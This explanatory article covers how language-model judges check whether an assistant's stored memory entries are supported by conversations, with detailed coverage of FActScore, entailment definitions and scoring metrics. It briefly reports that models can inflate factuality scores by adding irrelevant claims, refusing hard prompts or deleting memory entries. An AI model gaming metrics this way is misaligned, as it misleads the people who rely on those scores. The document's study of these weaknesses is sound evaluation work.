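# Checking whether a stored memory supports a fact with language-model judges: FActScore, MiniCheck and their reliability

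## What it means for a text to support a fact

Checking a statement against a text is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The task is to decide whether a text, the *reference*, supports a statement, the *claim*. The reference may be a document, a conversation or a set of notes. People can do this work, but it is slow and costs money, so developers often use a model instead. Any model that does this task is a *checker*. Some checkers are small models that researchers trained only for this task. Others are general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, that follow a written instruction. These are usually called *LLM judges*.

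The task is important for the memory of AI assistants. An LLM can read only so much text at once, and it keeps nothing between conversations unless the software around it saves something. Assistants and agents (LLM systems that carry out tasks over many steps) therefore keep notes about their users and past work. In later conversations, they treat these notes as established facts, often without checking the original exchange, so a wrong note can keep causing errors for months.

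### How an assistant writes its notes

A *memory entry* is one such note, usually a sentence that a model has composed from a conversation, and the *memory store* is the whole collection. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to fill a store. An LLM reads the latest pair of messages, normally one from the user and one from the assistant, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages. It then extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. For each new fact, the system looks up the ten most similar entries in the store, and the LLM chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an old entry with it, delete an old entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building and training agent memory, has the same two stages and nearly the same four operations. The second stage compares the new entry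 with older entries, not with what the user typed.

Suppose a user named Dana tells her assistant, "I might move to Lyon in May if the job comes through", and the system stores "Dana is moving to Lyon in May". Replacing "I" with "Dana" is harmless and necessary, since someone reading the note later couldn't tell who "I" was. Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own is called *decontextualization*. But the system also dropped "might" and the condition about the job.

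Real memory systems often record a plan as a fact. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) opens with a user who is thinking about moving to Seattle and whom the system records as living there. The paper tests Mem0 and Zep's Graphiti on 147 constructed conversations, asking for the user's current situation after each session. Of the plans that users later abandoned or never settled, Mem0 presented 35.2% as current fact at some point while they were still open, and Graphiti 27.3%. Yet Mem0 answered 78.9% of the questions at the end of the conversations correctly. A test at the end can miss the error because a user who goes through with a plan tends to mention it, and that later message corrects the memory.

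### Two checks that are easy to confuse

We can ask two different questions about Dana's entry. The first is whether the conversation supports it. For this question, the entry is the claim and the conversation is the reference. The correct verdict is "unsupported" because Dana spoke of a possibility.

The other check is whether the store supports a given fact. Someone who wants to know whether the memory holds the answer to a question runs this check, with the fact as the claim and the store as the reference. If the fact is "Dana is moving to Lyon in May", the correct verdict is "supported", because the store contains that sentence. For "Dana's move to Lyon depends on a job", the correct verdict is "unsupported", although Dana said exactly this. The two checks give opposite verdicts on each sentence, and all of these verdicts are correct.

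Even a perfect checker will mark a false memory as supported if it checks against the store, because the store contains that memory. Checking against the store shows what it contains and what it has lost. Only checking against the conversation helps show whether the entries should be believed. When a developer reports that a memory is 90% accurate, the figure means little unless the reader knows which text was used as the reference.

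Checking a memory against the conversation also requires the system to keep the conversation. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, stores in each record the extracted summary, the verbatim words behind it, a timestamp and a pointer to the place in the transcript. If a system keeps only the summary, its users can't check it against what was said.

### Support, entailment and attribution

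A reference *supports* a claim if a careful reader of the reference alone would conclude that the claim holds. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) defines the checker as a function, A(d, c) → {0, 1}, which takes a document d and a claim c and returns 1 only if d fully supports *all* the information in c. Because of this requirement, the claim about Dana fails even though her name, the city and the month match the conversation, since the certainty of the move does not.

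This notion has several precursors, including one from the grading of summaries. In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed splitting summaries into *summary content units*, short pieces of content that a grader can look for one at a time, however each summary words them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) modeled its *atomic facts* on these units. Each atomic fact is a short sentence that carries one piece of information.

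A second source of this idea is the study of *entailment*, in which one text follows from another. Recognising entailment, a task now more often called natural language inference, became the subject of an annual competition in 2005. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, gives the standard definition, due to Ido Dagan and others, that text T entails hypothesis H if a person reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. The reader may use ordinary background knowledge, but H must not follow from that knowledge alone. The challenge's test data already involved the splitting and rewriting that later checkers rely on. For example, the organisers made four hypotheses from one news sentence about Martha Stewart leaving prison and appearing, made over, on the cover of *Newsweek*. In one hypothesis, they replaced "prison"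 with the prison's full name.

The standard definition is based on what readers would infer, which can include things the text doesn't entail. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues point out that anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now", which the text doesn't entail. In their revision, T entails H if a typical reader *would be justified in* inferring what H states from what T states. This revision suits Dana's case because a hurried reader might conclude that she is moving, whether or not the words justify it.

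Korman and colleagues still rely on a reader's judgment rather than formal logic. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for anyone who knows where Paris is. "Most of the passengers survived" entails that some died, even though the sentence would be strictly true if nobody had. They also show that more text can cancel an entailment. "I've accepted the job in Lyon" no longer supports the same conclusion when it is followed by "they withdrew the offer yesterday", so the reference has to be everything Dana had said by the time of writing. Nor does a text always entail what follows from its own conclusions. If each of two steps makes its conclusion only very likely, the first text may not justify the final conclusion. So even if an entry passes the check against the conversation and a fact passes the check against the entry, the conversation might not support the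 fact.

The most direct predecessor is a Google framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) uses it to check whether a chatbot's statements are supported by the documents it was given. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the source is a Wikipedia paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though it never gives his age, because any reader can work it out from the two dates.

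A statement has to be interpretable before it can be tested. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say who he is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is acceptable if the reader knows when it was written. Dana's entry also needs a timestamp, because "in May" could otherwise refer to May of any year.

Dana's entry fails the test because "According to the conversation, Dana is moving to Lyon in May" is false. A system could instead have stored "Dana may move to Lyon in May if she gets a job", which passes. The extraction prompt in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) makes the model mark each statement as direct, reported, an assumption, an intent or a piece of advice, which would give the system a way to record that the move is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues instead treat such plans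 as faithful statements that are not yet true, since they want systems to hold a plan back until the user confirms it. That policy is sensible, but the conversation still doesn't support the stored sentence, which presents a possible move as settled.

### Unsupported claims can be true

Suppose Dana does get the job and moves to Lyon in May. The entry is now true, but it was unsupported when the system wrote it, because nothing in the conversation had settled whether she would move. A false entry can also be supported. If Dana jokingly tells her assistant that she lives in Paris, and nothing in the text shows that she is joking, then the text supports "Dana lives in Paris" even though it is false.

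Korman and colleagues give a cleaner example. "Albany is the capital of New York" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" are both true, but the first does not support the second. A checker that returns "supported" here has used its *parametric knowledge*, what it learned in training, instead of the reference. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between factuality errors, where the output conflicts with the world, and faithfulness errors, where it departs from the input. The entry about Lyon is a faithfulness error regardless of what Dana ends up doing.

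Min and colleagues prefer to ask whether a named source supports a fact, even for encyclopedic facts, whose truth one could try to check directly. They think truth should depend on a source the user trusts. Rashkin and colleagues also don't judge factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. No encyclopedia covers Dana's plans, so what she said is usually the only evidence anyone has.

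"Unsupported" also covers two situations that need different fixes. The conversation may not address the claim, or it may contradict it, as it would if Dana had said she was staying put. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) assesses support and contradiction separately, so that missing evidence does not count as evidence against a claim. In one of its unedited examples, which resembles Dana's, the history records that a woman aspires to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory describes her as "actively building" it.

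### How to score a checker

Testing a checker requires claims that careful human readers have already labeled as supported or unsupported. For example, two checkers might judge 100 entries from a store, 90 of which the conversation supports. The first checker reads the texts and makes some mistakes. The second returns "supported" every time without reading anything.

| Human verdict | First checker: supported | First checker: unsupported | Second checker: supported | Second checker: unsupported |
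|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (90) | 85 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Unsupported (10) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 90% for both checkers. The *true positive rate*, the share of supported claims that a checker calls supported, is 94.4% (85/90) for the first and 100% for the second. The *true negative rate*, the share of unsupported claims that a checker calls unsupported, is 50% for the first and 0% for the second. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of these two rates, is 72.2% for the first and 50% for the second, the same as expected from coin tosses.

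Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this average is the right basis for choosing a judge. In one of their examples two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contain one. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, but it finds 57% of the violations where judge A finds 76%, and balanced accuracy puts A ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. They also give a reason that applies directly to comparisons between memory systems. If a share x of a store is sound, the share that the checker will report as sound is

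y = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x),

where TPR and TNR are the two rates. Any real difference between two stores therefore shrinks by the factor TPR + TNR − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the first checker the factor is 0.44, so two stores that differ by 20 percentage points in soundness appear to differ by about 9. For the second checker the factor is zero and all stores look alike.

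*Cohen's kappa* answers a different need. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same number of each verdict but assigned them to claims at random. The human readers and the first checker both call 90 claims supported and 10 unsupported, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through the same counts. The second checker has a kappa of exactly 0.

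Kappa has a known weakness: it changes with the proportion of supported claims. A checker that is right on 95% of supported claims and 95% of unsupported ones has a kappa of 0.90 when the two kinds are equally common, 0.76 when 90% of the claims are supported, and 0.26 when 99% are. Its balanced accuracy is 95% in all three cases. Collot and colleagues add that agreement is the wrong quantity to measure when the true labels are known. Often, though, only the opinions of several annotators who disagree are available, and kappa is then a fair way to compare a model with a person or one person with another.

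Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, which may not suit a memory system. If a checker wrongly rejects a sound entry, the assistant may have to ask Dana again where she lives, whereas wrongly accepting the Lyon entry may lead the assistant to book her a removal van.

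## FActScore: counting supported atomic facts

A checker judges one claim at a time, but developers usually want a single score for a whole text or memory store. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to compute such a score. It splits a text into atomic facts, checks each against a reference, and reports the share that the reference supports.

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for long answers from language models, which tend to be partly right. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Graders who judge whole sentences can add a label for partial support, but people often disagree about when it applies. They can instead fail every sentence that contains an error, but then a text with two thirds of its facts right may score zero, the same as a text with a tenth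 right.

### The definition

Let M be the model under test, y the text it writes for a prompt x, A_y the list of atomic facts in y, and C the reference. Then

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A_y,

FActScore(M) = the average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers.

The term 1[C supports a] equals 1 if the reference supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model writes two biographies, one with 24 of 30 facts supported and the other with 2 of 10. The texts score 80% and 20%, and the model's score is their average, 50%, although the reference supports 26 of the 40 facts, or 65%. Every text counts equally, so a fact has more weight in a text with fewer facts.

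The definition rests on three assumptions:

1. Whether the reference supports a fact is beyond debate.
2. Every fact is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the reference do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because biographies mostly consist of specific, checkable statements and Wikipedia rarely contradicts itself about a person.

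FActScore measures *precision*, the share of what the model wrote that is supported, but not *recall*, the share of what the model should have written that it did write. One biography of Mary I of England in the paper is almost entirely accurate but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession, and this omission doesn't lower its score. The average also excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues therefore advise reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per text alongside the score.

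### What human fact-checkers found

The researchers first computed the score by hand. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, sampling evenly across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT then split every biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the result, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

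A different group of annotators checked the facts against English Wikipedia and marked each one as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. They were freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check.

| System | Facts per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | No answer | FActScore | Agreement between annotators |
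|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5 | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3 | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 | 88% |

The score is the supported share divided by the share of prompts answered. For ChatGPT that is 50.0/85.8, or 58.3%. Irrelevant facts count as failures and account for more than half of the points PerplexityAI lost. Some irrelevant facts were off topic, because PerplexityAI often copied search results about something else. Others depended on an earlier mistake. For example, one biography wrongly said that the singer Ylona Garcia was in a certain TV show, so the annotators marked the fact that it is a TV show as irrelevant.

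PerplexityAI could have scored 100 by copying the right Wikipedia page. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported facts, a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence by only a word or two. For example, it changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year". Its citations didn't help identify the supported sentences, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one. So a memory entry that points to its source still needs checking.

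The agreement figures come from the tenth of the data that two people labeled independently. Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements concerned facts whose support was debatable, while 21% were mistakes. For example, according to Wikipedia, the cricketer Jack Leach joined England's squad on 16 March 2018 and made his debut in the second match, in Christchurch. The annotators disagreed on whether this supports "He made his Test debut for England in March 2018". So the assumption that support is not debatable occasionally fails even for biographies, and 88% agreement leaves a fair amount of noise in PerplexityAI's score.

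Some of the unsupported facts were true. The researchers searched the wider web for 30 that ChatGPT had given about little-known people and confirmed three.

### How the automatic version works

Checking by hand costs $4 a text, so few developers can afford to do it for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator that uses language models to do the checking in up to four steps.

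In the first step, decomposition, the software splits the text into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT with an instruction to break it into independent facts. In the code that Min (2023) released, the prompt also contains eight worked examples, seven that are fixed and one that resembles the sentence being broken down.

The software stores Wikipedia as passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). For each fact, it then retrieves the five passages from the person's page that match it best.

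The software then puts the passages and the fact into a prompt that ends with "True or False?" and sends it to a language model. With an open model, it compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. ChatGPT did not expose these probabilities, so the software searches its reply for the two words. A reply with neither word counts as "supported" unless it contains "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information", so the software can accept a fact based on an unclear reply.

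In an optional last step, a different model hides the tokens of the fact one at a time, skipping very common words, and estimates how likely each hidden token is from passages on the same page. A token that never occurs in those passages gets a probability of zero. The fact passes if the average probability is above 0.3. When the estimator combines this test with the prompt, a fact must pass both to count as supported.

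The masked-token test can catch a model that relies on its own assumptions. The prompted model accepted the unsupported fact "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", apparently because of the name, but the masked-token test rejected it based on a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. The test would probably be less useful for Dana's entry about Lyon, where the error is a missing "might", because it only examines words that are present in the claim.

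None of these steps checks whether a fact is relevant, although the human annotators did. This can inflate scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues graded models with VeriScore, a later metric of the same family, and precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points once they filtered out irrelevant claims. Models can also learn to raise their scores with irrelevant claims. One training method rewarded every supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained irrelevant claims.

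### How close the estimates came

Min and colleagues compared the estimated scores with the human scores. Their *error rate* is the absolute difference between the two scores, in percentage points. The table gives each estimated score with its error rate in brackets. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model trained to follow instructions.

| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
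| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
| Masked tokens only | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and masked tokens | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
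| ChatGPT, passages | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT, passages and masked tokens | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

Without passages, ChatGPT relied only on its parametric knowledge and accepted 90.1% of the facts in its own biographies, while people accepted 58.3%. Passages removed most of this error. Min and colleagues report that in most of its remaining mistakes, ChatGPT accepted an unsupported fact. Its estimates are too high for all three systems.

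The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but no evaluator in the table stays below 2% for all three systems. Reaching that figure requires using Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a different evaluator for PerplexityAI. Someone grading a new system doesn't have the human scores needed to choose the right evaluator. Min and colleagues recommend running both Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens and ChatGPT with passages. In a small trial outside biographies, on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, the estimate was 7.4 points too high.

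On InstructGPT's biographies, random verdicts have an error rate of 7.5, about half that of Inst-LLaMA with passages. Random verdicts don't depend on any text, and their error is low here only because the true score happens to be near 50.

### Why errors cancel out

The error rate compares averages, so it can be small even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If the reference supports 60 of 100 facts, a checker that wrongly accepts 10 unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 10 supported ones still reports 60. A checker that makes the same 10 false acceptances but no false rejections reports 70, so it has a higher error rate despite making half as many mistakes.

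| | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Wrong verdicts | Reported score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs both ways | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Errs only by accepting | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The checker with twice as many wrong verdicts has a perfect error rate. This is harmless if only the average matters. But a memory system that uses the verdicts to decide which entries to keep will store 10 unsupported entries and discard 10 supported ones.

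How well the two kinds of error cancel also depends on the share of facts that are supported. The checker that errs both ways has a true positive rate of 83.3% and a true negative rate of 75%. If it keeps these rates on a text where 90 of 100 facts are supported, it will wrongly reject 15 and wrongly accept 2 or 3, so it will report about 77.5 supported facts. If only 20 are supported, it will report about 37. Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens shows a similar pattern: its estimates are nearly exact for the two weaker systems but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. The share of supported facts may not fully explain this, because PerplexityAI's errors may also have been harder to judge.

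The paper's appendix scores the individual verdicts. It uses *F1*, which combines the share of rejected facts that are really unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the checker rejects. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + wrong verdicts),

where "caught" is the number of unsupported facts that the checker rejects. In the 60-fact example, the checker that errs both ways catches 30 of the 40 unsupported facts and has an F1 of 75%. The one that errs only by accepting catches the same 30 and has an F1 of 86%.

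| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and masked tokens | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

On ChatGPT's biographies, Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens has an error rate of 0.4 and an F1 of 70.5%. The annotators rejected 41.7% of these facts and the estimator rejected 41.3%, but the F1 implies that they agreed on only about 29 rejections per 100 facts. So the estimator wrongly accepted about 12 facts in every 100 and wrongly rejected about 12 others, which is slightly worse than the invented example above. These counts are approximate because the F1 test used facts that annotators had corrected. The lowest error rate, 0.1 for Inst-LLaMA with passages on PerplexityAI, comes with an F1 of 51.1%, or nearly two wrong verdicts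 for every unsupported fact caught.

ChatGPT with passages is the best of these evaluators at judging single facts for all three systems. Its average is less accurate than that of Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens on two of them because its mistakes mostly go in one direction. It is still the better of the two for judging individual memory entries, even though Inst-LLaMA looks better by the paper's headline figure.

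Min and colleagues also examined 30 of the model's mistakes. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence for or against the fact. Often the model would have needed the whole page to decide, for example to confirm that an actor did not appear in a film. In another 17%, other passages led the model to the wrong verdict, and in just 3% it had the right passage and still gave the wrong verdict. A developer can avoid much of this problem by fitting the whole conversation into the prompt, but a history of many months will still need retrieval.

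Cancellation helps less when nearly every fact is true, as is now the case for the best models on this task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reuses the biography prompts with a different procedure. OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims that are relevant to the prompt, then looks them up on the web in batches of ten and marks each as true, false or unsure. The card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports errors in 1.0% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and 5.7% of o3's when the tested models can browse. Without browsing, the figures are 3.7% and 24.2%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. If 1% of claims are false and a checker wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones, it will report an error rate of about 3%, and about two thirds of the claims it rejects will be true.

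### Rebuilding the method with open models

The original estimator depends on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which cost money and can be changed or withdrawn by OpenAI. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rewrote the software to run with any compatible model from Hugging Face, a public library of models. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo on the biographies that Min and colleagues had annotated.

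To evaluate decomposition, they matched each fact a model produced with the most similar fact from the human annotators and measured how similar the wording was. Gemma averaged 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen scored low largely because it added explanations of its own reasoning. The score covers only the facts a model produced, so leaving facts out barely affects it.

The models differed much more when they judged support:

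| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Gemma's total of 12.2 is close to the original evaluators' totals of 12.7 (ChatGPT with passages) and 11.7 (Inst-LLaMA with masked tokens). Olmo was nearly the best at splitting sentences but accepted far too many facts, so skill at one step evidently doesn't carry over to the other. Qwen was off by at most 0.3 points on InstructGPT's biographies but by 18.9 on PerplexityAI's, so a developer who had tested it only on InstructGPT's would have thought it excellent.

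The table also shows how much an evaluator can understate real differences. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI is 29 points in the human scores, 24.7 with ChatGPT with passages as the evaluator, 18.5 with Gemma and 9.8 with Qwen.

Lage and Ostermann then ran the whole method with Olmo for decomposition and Gemma for the verdicts, and graded biographies by ten models. These came from a larger collection of 500 people, for which Min and colleagues had published estimates from both of their recommended evaluators. Five of the ten models show the pattern:

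| Model graded | ChatGPT, passages | Inst-LLaMA, passages and masked tokens | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The correlation between the OpenFActScore results and either set of original estimates is above 0.99, yet GPT-4 scores 73, 60 or 50 depending on the software. A constant gap or a change of scale doesn't affect a correlation, and a high correlation is easy to get when the models range from very poor to good. It is weaker evidence about how models with similar scores rank. GPT-4, for example, is ahead of ChatGPT in two columns and behind it in the other. Amatya and colleagues found the same problem with more recent models. When they compared five training methods, the choice of judge and of evidence source each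 changed the results more than any of the methods did. A FActScore is therefore useful for comparing texts that the same software graded against the same reference, provided the gap is large. It is much less useful for estimating what share of a text is accurate.

### Scoring a store of five entries

The formula carries over to memory if the entries take the place of the biography and the conversation takes the place of Wikipedia. Suppose an assistant has stored five entries about Dana:

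- Dana is a nurse.
- Dana is allergic to penicillin.
- Dana's sister lives in Ghent.
- Dana prefers morning appointments.
- Dana is moving to Lyon in May.

If the conversation supports all of them except the one about Lyon, the store scores 4/5, or 80%. The score also depends on how the entries are split. If a decomposer turns the Lyon entry into two unsupported facts, one about the city and one about the month, the score drops to 4/6, or 67%.

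The released software accepts a custom reference, so a developer could load the conversation as a page titled "Dana". But it would give a much lower score, because by default it penalizes texts with fewer than ten facts. Min and colleagues added this penalty to stop models from scoring well with very short answers. The code multiplies the score by exp(1 − 10/n) for n facts. With five facts the factor is 0.37, so Dana's store gets 29%, and even a store with all five entries supported would get 37%. Setting the parameter "gamma" to zero turns the penalty off.

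All three assumptions also hold less well for a memory store. Support is often debatable because people talk to an assistant more loosely than editors write an encyclopedia. If Dana once asked for a 9 a.m. slot, some readers will count that as support for the claim that she prefers mornings, and others won't. The entries also differ in importance. The store would still score 80% if the Lyon entry were right and the penicillin entry wrong, but that mistake could put her in hospital.

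The assumption that the reference doesn't contradict itself fails when Dana's circumstances change. If she says in January that she lives in Lille and in June that she has moved, the conversation contains evidence for both addresses. The software selects passages by their similarity to the claim, regardless of date, so the checker may receive only the January message and label an outdated entry "supported".

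Because the score doesn't measure recall, a system can improve it by deleting entries. Deleting the Lyon entry would raise the store's score to 100%, and the score would stay at 100% if the system then deleted the penicillin allergy.

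## How the choice of atomic facts changes the score

Dana's five entries scored 80% or 67%, depending on whether the Lyon entry counted as one fact or two. FActScore's formula takes the list of facts as given, so the score depends on the model and prompt that produced the list.

### How many facts a biography contains

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the score changes with the method used to split a text into facts. They used seven methods to split the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 language models. The same checker, Inst-LLaMA with passages and masked tokens, judged all the facts.

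| Splitting method | Facts per biography | Facts that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
| FActScore's examples, new instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9 |
| PredPatt, a grammar-based program | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |
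| FActScore's prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3 |
| Prompt with more finely split examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0 |

The finest split has more than twice as many facts as the coarsest, but both give a score of 33.0. Wanner and colleagues produced the finest split by rewriting the prompt's examples by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact states a property of one thing or a relation between things.

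The low score comes from PredPatt, which turned a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". One in seven of PredPatt's facts has no basis in the original sentence, and FActScore counts them as errors in the biography. This can change the ranking of models. With FActScore's own prompt, GPT-4 scores 9 points higher than Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model, but with PredPatt it scores 0.9 points lower.

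Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised average scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points. They also propose rating a splitting method by the number of supported facts it extracts per text. That measure favors their own prompt, but listing every fact twice would double a method's rating.

Models rarely split an answer into the same claims as people do. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims. GPT-3.5, given only a definition of an atomic claim, scored an F1 of 8.3% for reproducing these claims word for word. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on 350 of the answers reached 41.1%. Exact matching penalizes harmless rewording, but the trained model still reached only 65.7% on a looser measure of similarity.

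### One paragraph with different scores

Suppose an assistant's summary reads "Dana is a nurse who works nights at a hospital in Lille. She has a sister in Ghent." The conversation supports everything except the night shifts. The table shows three ways to split the summary into atomic facts, with a correct verdict for each fact.

| Split | Supported | Unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per sentence | Dana has a sister in Ghent | Dana is a nurse who works nights at a hospital in Lille | 1/2 = 50% |
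| Separate facts | Dana is a nurse; Dana works at a hospital; the hospital is in Lille; Dana has a sister; the sister lives in Ghent | Dana works nights | 5/6 = 83% |
| Cumulative facts | Dana is a nurse; Dana has a sister; Dana has a sister in Ghent | Dana is a nurse who works nights; Dana is a nurse who works nights at a hospital; Dana is a nurse who works nights at a hospital in Lille | 3/6 = 50% |

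The separate and cumulative splits both contain six facts, but the cumulative one repeats the mistake three times, so only the separate split shows a developer exactly which detail to correct. Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt produced cumulative facts from the sentence about Nash, probably because the examples in the prompt have the same pattern.

### Facts that lose their subject

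Splitting an entry into atomic facts can also hide an error. Suppose Dana has a brother-in-law called Marc, who is allergic to peanuts, and a colleague called Marc, who isn't. Her assistant confuses them and stores "Marc from work is allergic to peanuts". A splitter may turn this into "Marc works with Dana" and "Marc is allergic to peanuts". The conversation supports both facts, each about a different Marc, so the false entry scores 100%.

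Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose adding only enough context to identify the subject. A *molecular fact* has to meet two criteria. It must keep its original meaning when read alone, and of the rewrites that do, it should be the one that the most documents would fully support. "Marc, Dana's colleague, is allergic to peanuts" meets both, and a checker can now reject it. "Marc, Dana's colleague who drives a red Renault, is allergic to peanuts" adds a detail that could make the check fail for reasons unrelated to the allergy.

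Their method uses GPT-4 Turbo twice. The model first names the subject of the fact and decides, from what it learned in training, whether several people have that name. If so, it picks a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the fact with that detail, taken from the original text. The model can't know about the two Marcs from its training, so a memory system would have to search its own store for people with the same name.

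Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A trained checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if it was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
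|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
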